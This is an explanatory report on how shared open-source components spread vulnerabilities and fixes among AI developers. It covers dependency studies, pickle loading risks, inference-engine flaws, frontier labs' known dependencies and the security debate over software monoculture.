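# How shared software spreads vulnerabilities and safeguards among AI developers

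## The software that AI developers share

AI developers are organisations that train, adapt or serve AI models. They write only part of the software they run and get the rest from open-source libraries, public datasets and paid services. Many use the same components, so a flaw in one component can reach many developers at once, and so can its fix. SGLang, a program that runs trained language models, contains a file that opens with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", which refers to a rival program. The security company Oligo Security found that the engineers who copied this file also copied a security flaw that let attackers run their own commands on the machine running SGLang.

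It is hard to say how far this applies to the frontier labs, the few developers that train the most capable models, because they publish little about their internal software. Anthropic, for example, said that it does not typically share as much technical detail as it did when explaining three faults in its systems (quoted in Willison, 2025, *17th September 2025*). Most of the evidence therefore comes from public code repositories.

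### From training data to a running model

A model learns from datasets, which are collections of text, code or images. People who build on models rarely name the datasets their work depends on. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and data, and at first found only 308 that named a dataset. Software is easier to trace because a Python project usually lists the libraries it needs in a text file.

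The training framework stores the model's numbers in large arrays, calculates with them and works out how to adjust each one to reduce the model's errors. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two such frameworks, PyTorch and JAX, as a core on which more specialised libraries build, such as those for image recognition or audio. Below the framework, a compiler translates the calculations into instructions for a particular chip, and GPU kernels, small programs for graphics processors, carry out individual demanding operations as fast as the hardware allows. A fault in these lower layers can be hard to recognise. InfoQ (2025) reported that in 2025 a latent bug in XLA, a compiler that other users of Google's TPU chips also rely on, affected requests to Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Two other faults overlapped with it, so the mix of complaints did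 not point to a single cause.

A training library, such as DeepSpeed, runs on top of the framework and organises a large training run, mainly by dividing the work among many chips. Ray, which often runs beside DeepSpeed, schedules work across clusters of machines. According to the PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*, developers recently used Ray in building Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, Cursor's Composer 2.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The foundation hosts Ray and has reason to advertise it, and it does not explain what Ray did in each case, but the list places a shared component in some large commercial projects. The foundation also reports that Hugging Face's training libraries now include DeepSpeed's method for splitting long texts across chips, so a developer can rely on DeepSpeed's work through another organisation's library.

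After training a model, the developer saves its weights, the numbers set during training, in a file. Many developers upload this file to a model hub, a site where others can download it and use the model as it is or train it further. Hugging Face, one such hub, hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026).

An inference engine runs a model by loading its weights and generating output. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, counted 200 inference engines and services in January 2026. Majidi, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving*, compared five engines and found vLLM in 1,821 established GitHub repositories and SGLang, the second most common, in 54. But Oligo Security notes that SGLang's GitHub page lists xAI, a frontier lab, among the companies that have adopted it.

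Many companies don't run their own models and instead send requests to another company's. A gateway is software that forwards an application's requests to different model providers, so programmers write the connection only once. Palmer (2026) writes in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* that businesses commonly use a gateway called LiteLLM to reach providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A gateway usually holds the access keys for every provider it connects to, so a flaw in it could expose them all.

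An evaluation framework gives a model tasks, records its answers and scores them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source example, with ready-made parts for multi-turn conversations, tool use and letting one model grade another. The institute, a government body, released Inspect in May 2024 and uses it for many of its tests of frontier models, according to its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. So even if a lab keeps all its training code private, the institute may still test the lab's models with public code.

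### Packages, dependencies and flaws

Developers get most of these components as packages. A package is an archive file with a version number, and a package registry is a site that stores packages for download. Python programmers use the Python Package Index, or PyPI, by default. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* describes it as open to all Python developers for publishing and downloading packages.

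A dependency is software that another program needs to run. It is direct if the developer chose to install it and transitive if it was installed because other software needs it. For a company that installs vLLM, vLLM is a direct dependency. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) explains that vLLM relies on outside kernel libraries such as FlashInfer for much of its heaviest calculation and cannot run without libraries of this kind. FlashInfer is then a transitive dependency of the company, which may never have heard of it. Of the 8,862 libraries that Ma and colleagues traced, 2,773 were only transitive dependencies.

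A flaw in any component can spread along a chain of dependencies to the projects at its end, according to *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025). But if a program never calls the flawed part of a library, an attacker may have no way to reach it, so a count of vulnerable dependencies tends to overstate the number of programs open to attack.

Developers decide how readily their projects accept new versions of a library. For an invented library called Postbox, the line "postbox>=2.0" in a project's requirements accepts version 2.0 or anything later, while "postbox==2.0" accepts only version 2.0. Programmers call the stricter form version pinning, and the pip documentation's *Repeatable Installs* describes how a single command can pin the transitive dependencies too. Pinning works because PyPI requires a new version number for any change to a package.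 Pinning a version therefore blocks all new releases, including both malicious ones and repairs.

New versions usually come from an automated build pipeline, a set of scripts that runs whenever someone changes a project's code. The scripts test the code, package it and often upload the package to the registry. To upload it, the pipeline needs permission to publish in the project's name, so an attacker who takes control of the pipeline can also publish in that name.

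A reported vulnerability normally receives a CVE number. The CVE Program, which maintains the public catalogue, describes this as a unique identifier that lets different parties know they are discussing the same flaw. CVE-2026-105192, for example, is a flaw in LMCache, a tool that stores an inference engine's intermediate results for reuse. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), attackers can run code without logging in if the operator has put the server on an address that other machines can reach, and the flaw had no fix in October 2026. This is known as remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands of their choosing on the victim's computer from elsewhere on the network. It is among the most serious kinds of flaw because the attacker can then read, copy or change whatever the program has access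 to.

### Why loading a model file can run code

A model in a computer's memory is a web of connected objects. To save or send it, a program has to turn that web into a single string of bytes, a step called serialization, and whoever receives the bytes has to rebuild the objects from them. Python's built-in tool for both jobs is pickle. The *pickle* page of the Python documentation opens with a warning that the module is not secure and that people should load pickle data only from sources they trust.

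Pickle is dangerous because of the instructions its files can contain. A pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out in order using a small built-in interpreter. Most of the instructions are harmless, such as "make a list" or "add this number", but two are more powerful. One imports any function that Python can find by name, and the other calls that function with whatever arguments the file supplies. Legitimate files need both because rebuilding a complicated object often requires a special function. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can use these two instructions to import Python's function for running operating-system commands and call it with a command written in the file. The command runs while the model is still loading, before anyone has used it.

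Pickle stores functions by name, without their code, so the attacker can name a function that every Python installation already has instead of putting a harmful program in the file. The remaining instructions can still rebuild a working model, so the victim may notice nothing.

Qin and colleagues distinguish code-based formats such as pickle from data-based formats, which allow only content that fits a fixed scheme. Safetensors, a data-based format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores the values of the weights and has no instruction for calling a function. It is less flexible than pickle, which can save almost any Python object. Qin and colleagues still found pickle-based models in 9.3% of popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026.

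Running programs also use pickle to send each other messages, and the flaw in vLLM and SGLang was in how they handled these messages. Both engines unpickled data that arrived over a network connection without checking who had sent it, so an attacker who could reach the connection could exploit the flaw without persuading anyone to download a model.

### Four forms of sharing

Two developers can share a component because they install the same package, one copied code from the other, both copied code from a third project, they use the same data or settings, or they hire the same supplier. A change spreads differently in each case.

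Suppose two companies use Postbox 2.0, which has a flaw. Company A lists Postbox in its requirements. An engineer at Company B pasted the one file they needed into B's own code and altered a few lines. In June the maintainers of Postbox fix the flaw and publish version 2.1. The next time A builds its product, the installer fetches version 2.1 and the flaw is gone. If A has pinned version 2.0, it keeps the flaw for longer, but a scanning tool can still flag it by comparing the name and version number in A's requirements with the CVE record. B's requirements don't list Postbox, so B gets neither the update nor the alert, and the flaw stays until someone recognises the pasted lines and fixes them by hand. However, if an attacker takes over the Postbox account in July and publishes a malicious version 2.2, A may install it within hours, while B is unaffected because it doesn't receive Postbox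 updates.

Corrections to a dataset reach the models trained on it late or not at all. The publisher can remove bad entries and release a clean version, but a model trained on the old version does not change until its developer retrains it. The same is true of any models derived from it. Settings are much like copied code in this respect. Thousands of people may paste a configuration from a tutorial, and a later correction to the tutorial does not change their files.

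Of the 200 inference systems that Pape and colleagues counted, 51 are managed platforms, all proprietary, where the supplier runs the engine and the customer only sends requests. Any change the supplier makes reaches every customer at once, whether it repairs a flaw or introduces one. Customers cannot inspect the software and usually cannot stay on the older version.

A single component can fall under several of these headings. For example, some developers install vLLM, others have copied code from it, and others rent a service that runs it. A fix to vLLM may therefore reach some users within a day and leave the rest exposed for years.

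### What spreads

These routes most obviously spread vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit, and repairs, which are changes that remove those flaws. A repair does not fully offset a vulnerability, because it usually comes later and reaches fewer people. Publishing a repair can even increase the risk to people who do not receive it, since attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

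A default is what a tool does when its user chooses nothing. Defaults can spread vulnerabilities or safeguards without an attacker, and often without anyone making a mistake. For example, most users of a library that loads model files will keep its default setting, so whether they are protected depends on whether the library restricts loading by default, even though they never made that choice.

The least visible of the four is a measurement error, which makes a model look better, worse or safer than it is. Pape and colleagues tested whether the inference engine alone could produce one. They ran five openly available models on four benchmarks, using five engines and a reference library from Hugging Face, and kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same. To remove deliberate randomness, they had every engine pick the most probable next word each time. One small reasoning model, DeepSeek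 R1 Distill Qwen 7B, solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with the reference library and 61.9% with an engine called Ollama. This 16.6-point gap was the largest in the main experiment, and the gap between engines reached 17.2 points when they repeated tests on another type of graphics processor. Many gaps were tiny. Another model's scores on the same mathematics problems in the main experiment differed by less than 0.1 percentage points between engines. The researchers traced the differences partly to the engines' different default settings and partly to small rounding effects from the methods that make engines fast.

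The 16.6-point gap was visible only because the model had been run on several engines. If every developer had tested it on Ollama, their scores would have agreed, and nobody comparing them would have had a reason to look further.

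## How far developers depend on the same components

Researchers usually draw a dependency graph to find out how many developers a flaw or fix in a shared component can reach. Each project or package is a point in the graph, with arrows pointing to the software it needs.

### Share, downstream count and depth

A component's share is the fraction of projects that use it. Its downstream count is the number of projects and packages that need it, directly or indirectly. Depth is the number of links in a chain of dependencies from a project to a component.

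In an invented example with five projects, Alder lists the library Postbox in its requirements. Birch and Cedar both list Courier, a library that depends on Postbox. Dogwood lists Switchboard, which depends on Courier and therefore on Postbox. Elm lists only Ledger, which has no dependencies.

| Library | Projects that list it | Projects that install it | Downstream count | Longest chain down to it |
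|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postbox | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 6 | 3 links |
| Courier | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 | 2 links |
| Switchboard | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 | 1 link |
| Ledger | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 | 1 link |

Postbox is the most widely used library. Four of the five projects install it, although only Alder's developers chose it. Its downstream count is six because Courier and Switchboard also depend on it. Counting only the libraries listed in the requirements files would make Courier look the most widely used.

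Depth affects how soon a developer gets a repair. Suppose Courier's maintainers have pinned Postbox 2.0, which has a flaw. Alder can move to the repaired version 2.1 the day it appears, but Birch, Cedar and Dogwood must wait until Courier's maintainers publish a release that accepts it. Each extra link adds another group of people who can delay the repair.

*How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (2025) uses another measure, dependency amplification, the number of a project's transitive dependencies divided by the number of its direct ones. Dogwood has two transitive dependencies and one direct one, so its amplification is two. In a sample of 500 projects from ten package registries, amplification exceeded ten in 28% of the projects from Maven, a Java registry, and in none of those from PyPI, a Python registry. For each package they choose, Python developers therefore get fewer additional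 packages than many Java developers do.

### What the dependency studies found

Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, drew a graph of 13,486 packages related to language models. They searched PyPI and npm, the main JavaScript registry, by keyword, then used a language model to pick out the relevant packages and had people review the doubtful ones. Of the packages in the graph, 99.3% had fewer than five direct dependents, while a few had more than a thousand. The openai package, which programs use to send requests to OpenAI's models, had 1,891 direct dependents and a downstream count of about 2,485. Pandas, a library for handling tables of data, had 1,864 direct dependents, and transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, had 1,043.

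Each package counts equally in these numbers, so an abandoned student project counts as much as a product with a million users. The numbers also cover people who build tools around models more than people who train them.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* comes closer to the second group. The researchers collected the public code of 52 language models, most of them from an earlier review of 395 papers, and recorded every package it imports. They found 482 packages, including 94 that come with Python itself. Of these packages, 60.1% appeared in a single repository and 11% in more than ten. The PyTorch framework appeared in over 40 of the 52 repositories. The average repository dates from 2021, so the sample is fairly old.

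The researchers then looked up the packages in a vulnerability database and found 890 known flaws. The database rated 4.5% of them critical, 30.2% high, 47.8% medium and 17.5% low. An earlier study of Python packages in general found a slightly smaller share of high-severity flaws, 25.4%. The most common type among the 890 was denial of service (262 cases), which lets an attacker crash or stall a program. Only 29 were of the type that lets an attacker run arbitrary code, but nine of those were critical.

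Three packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, accounted for 632 of the 890 flaws, but they aren't necessarily the three that most models rely on. The number of known flaws in a package correlated only weakly with the number of repositories using it, and the correlation wasn't statistically significant. These counts also depend on how hard people have looked for flaws, and half of the flaws had been in released software for more than 56 months before anyone disclosed them.

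Of the 33 repositories whose version requirements the researchers checked, 25 (75.8%) allowed at least one dependency version with a known flaw. Only nine of the 52 repositories, mostly the popular ones, had accepted a change that addressed a vulnerability. Together they had accepted 100 such changes, 79 of which updated a dependency to a newer version. Half of these updates came within 11 days of the repaired version's release, but the slowest took 502 days.

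Ma and colleagues' dataset, LLMSCBench, is a snapshot of Hugging Face from July 2025. They started with 3,859 finished applications, of which 2,008 listed the models they used, giving 2,975 models. An automated crawler then used the site's records of fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model) to trace the models these came from and the models other people had made from them, which brought the total to 109,211.

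The often-quoted figure of 42.8% is the share of models that rely on other models among the 2,975 that applications used directly. The study also traces 98,436 models, 90.1% of the full collection, back to 161 models. That share is partly a result of how the crawler gathered models, which was by looking for relatives of those already in use, so it doesn't apply to Hugging Face as a whole. The researchers found only 68 links between datasets, which they attribute mainly to poor documentation.

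The libraries behind these applications form long chains. Ma and colleagues found that seven was the most common depth (46.6% of chains) and 15 the maximum, while Hu and colleagues had found an average of only 1.59 and a maximum of nine. The two results are compatible because Hu and colleagues included only packages related to language models, whereas Ma and colleagues followed each chain to a package with no dependencies of its own. A flaw in a general-purpose library near the bottom of a chain would not appear in Hu and colleagues' smaller graph.

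Ma and colleagues also found that 49% of the applications depended on a library with a known flaw. Updating could have removed at least one such flaw from about 70% of those. Many of the applications are probably small demonstrations, since 2,498 of them had at most 50 likes.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines 48 open-source projects chosen to fill every role in an AI system, from collecting data to serving a model. It includes a project only if a primary source, such as an engineering blog, documents its use in production. The projects list 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 packages. For every line of code in the projects themselves, transitive dependencies add nearly four more. Much of the total comes from general infrastructure, such as software for packaging programs and collecting logs, which developers outside AI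 also use.

The 48 projects are an assembled example, and perhaps no company runs all of them, so the count of 11,508 doesn't measure how much any two developers share. The count also leaves out graphics drivers and the transitive dependencies of components written in C and C++, so a real system could contain more.

Developers have a wide choice of inference engines and services, of which Pape and colleagues counted 200. But when Majidi and colleagues compared vLLM with four rivals, they found that it led in every category of repository, from model training to cloud deployment.

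### Why a listed dependency is not the same as exposure

A project that depends on a flawed library is exposed only if an attacker can exploit the flaw in that project. For most flaws, the project must have installed an affected version and must run the flawed code under its actual settings, and the attacker must be able to get harmful data to that code.

The version is the easiest to check. *PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) compares the versions of a dependency that a package allows with the versions known to be vulnerable. It calls the exposure "guaranteed" if every allowed version is vulnerable and "potential" if only some are. Suppose Postbox 2.0 is flawed and 2.1 is safe. The requirement "postbox==2.0" then gives guaranteed exposure, "postbox>=2.0" gives potential exposure, and "postbox==2.1" gives neither.

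Mahon and colleagues examined 378,573 PyPI packages and found guaranteed exposure in 4,655 (1.2%) and potential exposure in 141,044 (37.3%). They checked for only 67 known flaws, so the true numbers are probably higher. The difference between guaranteed and potential exposure matters for the 75.8% of model repositories mentioned above, because that figure includes requirements of both types. A fresh installation under a loose requirement normally fetches the newest version, which is often safe. But Mahon and colleagues point out that the installer keeps an old, vulnerable version if it already satisfies the requirement.

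Even "guaranteed exposure" in this sense means only that the flawed code is on the machine. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, tested how often the presence of such code matters. They ran two common scanners on a small set of open-source projects, including a music-library manager and a date-handling library, and then read the code behind each warning. They confirmed nine of the 113 reported vulnerabilities, so 92% of the warnings were false alarms. In one Ruby project, the scanners reported ten flaws in a large library, nearly all involving web attacks, but the project used a small part of the library unrelated to the web. Automatically checking whether each project used the flawed functions cut the warnings to 42 and kept all nine real ones.

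The projects were unrelated to AI and the sample was small, so we can't assume the 92% applies to AI developers. *CAPE* (2026) gives a lower figure from a larger sample. Of 6,138 flaws that a scanner reported in 30 projects, 43.3% were in code that the program had no apparent way to reach. The figure was 53.1% for JavaScript and TypeScript projects and 27.4% for Python projects, which tend to use more of what they install.

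Both results depend on deciding correctly that a program never uses a piece of code, which is hard in Python. A Python program can pass functions around like any other data, so a tool that reads the code without running it may not be able to tell which function the program will call. In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) ran two command-line programs to check one such tool's results. In the first, the tool had marked 123 of the program's own functions as unreachable, but 113 of them ran. In the second, 19 of 24 ran. The tool would also have dismissed five security warnings in the first program, all in functions that ran. The researchers chose programs for which the tool's results differed from a hand-drawn map, so its usual error rate may be much lower. Still, a team that ignores every flaw its tool marks as unreachable could miss some real ones.

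Settings can block an attack too. *SCARVA* (2026) describes a flaw in Brotli, a compression library built into the database MongoDB. MongoDB contains the flawed code and a path that reaches it, but the default configuration never uses that path. An operator who changes the configuration could become exposed without installing anything new.

Network restrictions are often the last barrier to an attack. Someone who can't connect to the server can't exploit the LMCache flaw or the message-handling flaw in vLLM and SGLang. Dependency graphs show the same dependence on vLLM whether a company runs it on a closed internal network or leaves it open to the internet, even though an outsider would first have to break into the closed network.

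A project can also be exposed to a flaw in a library it doesn't list. Some Python packages include compiled copies of libraries written in other languages, and these copies don't appear as dependencies. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) identifies 39 packages that include such a copy with a known flaw and have a path from their Python code to the flawed function.

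All of this concerns accidental flaws. It is much less reassuring about a malicious release, because the attacker can choose when the harmful code runs.

### What is known about frontier labs

Information about the frontier labs' own software comes from a few types of public document, which differ a good deal in what they can establish.

A technical report is good evidence of what a developer used to build a particular model. The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026), for example, names VeRL as the library for reinforcement learning, vLLM as the engine that generated the model's answers during training, and FlashAttention-2 as one of the low-level components. Nothing suggests that its developer is a frontier lab, but a frontier lab's report could provide the same information. A tool's absence from a report is only weak evidence that the developer didn't use it, since no report lists everything.

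Engineering posts tend to be narrower and very reliable on their one subject. For example, Anthropic's account of the XLA bug shows that the compiler was part of the system answering customers' requests, but not what else Anthropic ran.

Outsiders can inspect the dependencies of open-source releases. OpenAI published gym, a reinforcement learning library, with a file that lists 15 dependencies. Zhou and colleagues resolved these to 32 packages, none with a known flaw. The list covers only gym, so it can't be used to infer what the code behind OpenAI's commercial models depends on. OpenAI is also a supplier, since more than 60,000 outside projects rely on gym.

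Projects' lists of adopters include many more companies but give much less detail about each. SGLang's project page lists xAI, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, NVIDIA and Cursor among its adopters, and describes the engine as part of the training of "many frontier models". SGLang's website refers to companies that use and support the project, and a company can support a project without running it. LMSYS (2026), the organisation that publishes the project's blog, calls SGLang "increasingly the shared layer underneath" production systems. A long list helps a project attract users, and a company's presence on it doesn't show whether the company uses SGLang for its main product or for one team's experiment. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure also rent computers to other businesses, so they may be listed because their customers run SGLang.

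Microsoft AI used the SGLang engine to fine-tune MAI-Thinking-1, according to *SGLang*, a page of personal notes by an outside observer (Lockwood, 2026).

| Developer | Shared component | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | XLA, in serving Claude Haiku 3.5 | Its explanation of the 2025 faults | Confirmed by the lab |
| OpenAI | 15 listed packages, in gym | Its published code | Confirmed by the lab, for gym only |
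| xAI | SGLang, purpose not given | SGLang's list of adopters | Claimed by the project |
| Microsoft | Ray, in building MAI-Thinking-1 | PyTorch Foundation | Claimed by the project's host |
| Microsoft | SGLang, in fine-tuning MAI-Thinking-1 | Lockwood's notes | Reported by a third party |
| NVIDIA | Ray, in building Nemotron 3 Ultra | PyTorch Foundation | Claimed by the project's host |

These are examples, and a full search of the labs' own publications could add to them.

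Studies of public repositories may reveal little about frontier labs, which can afford to write much of their software themselves. The table partly supports this. Neither of the two confirmed entries shows a frontier lab running its main models on a public inference engine. The only entry that might is xAI's, which comes from the project. Neither vLLM's large lead on GitHub nor the 75.8% share of model repositories that allow a flawed version is a sound estimate for these companies.

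However, private software can still have shared dependencies. Anthropic compiled some of its work with XLA, and a bug in XLA affected its customers. Engineers can also import PyTorch into private programs as easily as into public ones. The objection is therefore strongest for the programs a lab has most reason to customise, such as its inference engine, and weaker for the underlying compilers and frameworks, which are hard to replace. One confirmed case is weak evidence for that distinction, but it shows that writing software privately does not necessarily make a lab independent.

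In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) warn that a model may appear to have few dependencies only because its developer discloses little. They used an AI agent to trace the models and datasets behind four unusually well-documented releases and found 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps, including some that the developers hadn't known about. A lab that lists few software dependencies may likewise have more than it discloses.

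A lab could disclose which components it depends on without publishing its code, by giving customers or a regulator a software bill of materials. This is an inventory of every direct and transitive dependency, like the one Zhou and colleagues produced for gym. Cesarano and Monperrus propose signed statements that would confirm where a component came from without revealing trade secrets. They expect that companies will eventually need pressure from regulators or contracts to provide these statements, because disclosure can increase their legal liability.

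## Monoculture and failures that happen together

When many developers depend on one component, a single flaw in it can make all their systems fail at about the same time. Sharing doesn't necessarily raise the total risk, though, because a developer who avoids the shared component needs a replacement, which may be less secure or contain the same mistake. Security researchers have argued about this since the early 2000s, at first mostly about Microsoft Windows.

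### Two kinds of monoculture

In farming, a monoculture is land planted with a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the word to computing environments where nearly every machine runs the same operating system and therefore has the same flaws. Its main concern was cascade failure, in which an attack spreads from one computer to the next without further effort from the attacker. Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers), spread quickly because the software on the next machine was easy to predict. Blaster, another worm, infected more than 1.4 million Windows systems in less than a month in 2003, according to *Risks of Monoculture* in Communications of the ACM.

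Geer and colleagues pointed out that spare computers don't solve this problem. A backup protects against random faults, because two machines rarely break on the same day. But if the backup has the same flaw as the original, a worm can infect both. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or a government.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. It shows that this can lead to worse decisions even without an attack, bug or sudden change in conditions.

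Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking available to both. They prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some shared ranking that each firm prefers to its own whatever its rival does, even though the two would hire better people on average if both used their own rankings.

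An invented example shows how this can happen. Alice is worth 10 to either firm, Bob 3 and Carol 0. Each firm's own ranking puts them in the right order 60% of the time and in reverse order otherwise. The shared ranking is right 68% of the time. If both firms use their own rankings, each gets an average value of 4.98. If one switches to the shared ranking, it gets 5.56 and its rival drops to 4.76. The rival then does better by switching too, which leaves both with 4.90. Although the shared ranking is more accurate, neither firm picks Alice when it is wrong. With separate rankings, one firm may still pick her when the other's ranking is wrong.

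Two AI developers that run SGLang share its flaws, which is a software monoculture. If they also use the same automated test to decide which models are safe to release, they share decisions too, and can make the same wrong one even if the test works as its designers intended.

### Ten developers and a common cause

Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that nobody fails is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 40%. The chance that all ten fail is about one in ten trillion. If instead all the risk comes from one shared component, either nobody fails or everybody does, so the chance of at least one failure and the chance of ten are both 5%.

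Real developers are somewhere in between. Suppose a fifth of each developer's risk comes from a common cause that has a 1% chance of occurring in any year and makes all ten fail. Each developer then needs a separate risk of about 4.04% to keep its total at 5%. The chance that nobody fails is 0.99 × 0.9596¹⁰, or about 66%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 34%. The chance that all ten fail is about 1%, nearly all of it from the common cause.

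| Source of each developer's 5% risk | At least one fails | At least five fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate causes | 40% | 0.006% | Practically 0 |
| One fifth common, the rest separate | 34% | 1% | 1% |
| Two causes, each shared by five developers | 9.75% | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| One cause shared by all | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The expected number of failures is 0.5 a year in every row. Sharing changes only how the failures cluster, so it doesn't change the expected harm if ten failures do exactly ten times the harm of one.

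Harm usually isn't proportional to the number of failures. If customers can switch to a working service when their own supplier fails, one failure is an inconvenience, but they have no alternative when all ten suppliers fail at once. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, for example, the expected harm is about 0.7 units when the causes are separate, 1.5 when a fifth of the risk is shared, and 5 when there is a single cause. Sharing software is therefore worse when customers rely on other suppliers as backups.

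A shared system is better than separate ones when a single failure anywhere would be a disaster. Suppose ten developers each hold a copy of the same dangerous information, and a thief needs only one copy. If each system has a 5% chance of being breached each year, the yearly chance of a theft is 40% with ten systems that fail independently and 5% with one system that all ten developers share.

These figures all assume that sharing leaves each developer's risk at 5%, but sharing could raise or lower it. A popular component attracts more attackers, but it may also have more people looking for its flaws. If joint maintenance cut the risk of a fully shared component from 5% to 1%, the chance of all ten failing would be the same as in the second row, but the chance of at least one failure would be 1% rather than 34%. A failure somewhere would be more likely with a fully shared component than with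 ten separate systems only if sharing raised each developer's risk above 40%.

The 5% is invented, and no public data would let anyone estimate the common share for frontier labs. The model also overstates how many developers a common cause would affect, since developers who use the same library often run different versions, with different settings and network restrictions.

### The argument for diversity, premise by premise

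Geer and colleagues' case for mixing operating systems needs roughly five premises:

1. Computers that run the same software have the same flaws.
2. An attack can reach many of them before their owners repair the flaw.
3. Computers that run different software have different flaws.
4. Running a mixture does not make the individual computers much easier to attack.
5. Many failures at once do more harm than the same number at different times.

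The fifth depends on the kind of harm, as the ten developers show. The others are claims about software, and critics have found problems with most of them.

Identical programs have identical flaws, but an operating system can make it harder for one attack to work on every copy. Many attacks depend on where a program keeps its data in memory, and the operating system can shuffle those locations each time the program starts. The program still works, but an attack written for one arrangement usually crashes it instead of taking control. This is called automated diversity. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, conclude that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is "a very sensible defense".

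They had developed the argument at a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly the same software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), also describes the limits of the defence. The defence works only with some probability, and it turns a break-in into a crash, which is little help to someone who needs the system to stay up. It also didn't cover interpreted languages, in which another program carries out the instructions one by one. This last limit matters a good deal for AI developers because Python is normally run this way. For example, shuffling the memory doesn't stop a malicious pickle file, because the file refers to functions by name and not by location.

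The premise about speed has better support. Geer and colleagues note that a patch for the flaw Slammer exploited had been available for six months when the worm struck. Many owners hadn't installed it, some because they didn't know how and others because they feared a hasty update would break an important system. A monoculture makes patches easier to distribute, since one patch fits every machine, but this helps only if owners install it.

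Birman and Schneider mainly object to the premise that a mixture of software leaves each computer about as safe as before. They divide attacks into three classes. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in a machine's setup, technology attacks exploit mistakes in the software itself, and trust attacks exploit one machine's willingness to accept requests from another. Experts can set up one standard configuration very carefully and copy it everywhere. They can't take the same care over hundreds of different machines, so a mixture will probably contain some with mistakes. A monoculture therefore reduces configuration attacks, even though it makes technology attacks worse.

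How much this matters depends on how common each class is. The workshop's participants believed that configuration mistakes were the largest source of weakness, but had no data to confirm it. They also expected attackers to change their methods once the easy mistakes were gone, so Birman and Schneider also wanted automated diversity.

In a trust attack, diversity can help the attacker. If ten machines trust one another, breaking into any one of them gives access to the rest. Suppose each program has a 5% chance of a flaw that lets someone in. The network has a 5% risk if all ten machines run the same program, and a 40% risk if they run ten different programs with independent flaws. These are the same numbers as for the ten developers, but here a single failure is enough for disaster. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), from Schneier on Security, the blog of *CyberInsecurity* co-author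 Bruce Schneier, similarly argues that a network is usually about as secure as its weakest component, so more variety gives an attacker more to try.

Diversity is more useful between organisations than within one. Two companies whose machines don't trust each other lose little by running different engines, and an attack that works on one may fail on the other. A company that runs both vLLM and SGLang on a network where they trust each other is exposed to the flaws of both.

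Schneier also thinks a small amount of diversity, such as two systems instead of one, helps little. The third row of the table partly supports this. Splitting ten developers evenly between two components cuts the chance that all ten fail from 5% to 0.25%, but nearly doubles the chance that at least half fail, from 5% to 9.75%. Geer and colleagues' limit of one half would therefore protect a society that can manage with half of its computers, but could make things worse for one that can't.

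Some uniformity is also unavoidable because computers need common formats and protocols to exchange data. Birman and Schneider call standards a form of monoculture for this reason. Two independently written programs that accept pickle files support the same dangerous instruction because it is part of the format.

### Which objections carry over from hiring

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) similarly examine the case against algorithmic monoculture and find it weaker than most critics believe. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper that defined the term, so he is partly reassessing his own work. Hedden and Raghavan mostly discuss hiring, and only some of their replies to critics apply to software.

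The best-known objection to monoculture is that if every firm uses the same algorithm, an applicant rejected by one firm will be rejected by all of them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is fixed. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate goes without a job whether or not the firms rank them the same way. When the rankings match, the second firm hires the first firm's runner-up. This reply doesn't apply to security flaws, because nothing limits how many developers a flaw can affect. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the reply fails where there is no such limit. For example, if every film academy used the same ranking, one actor could win all the awards.

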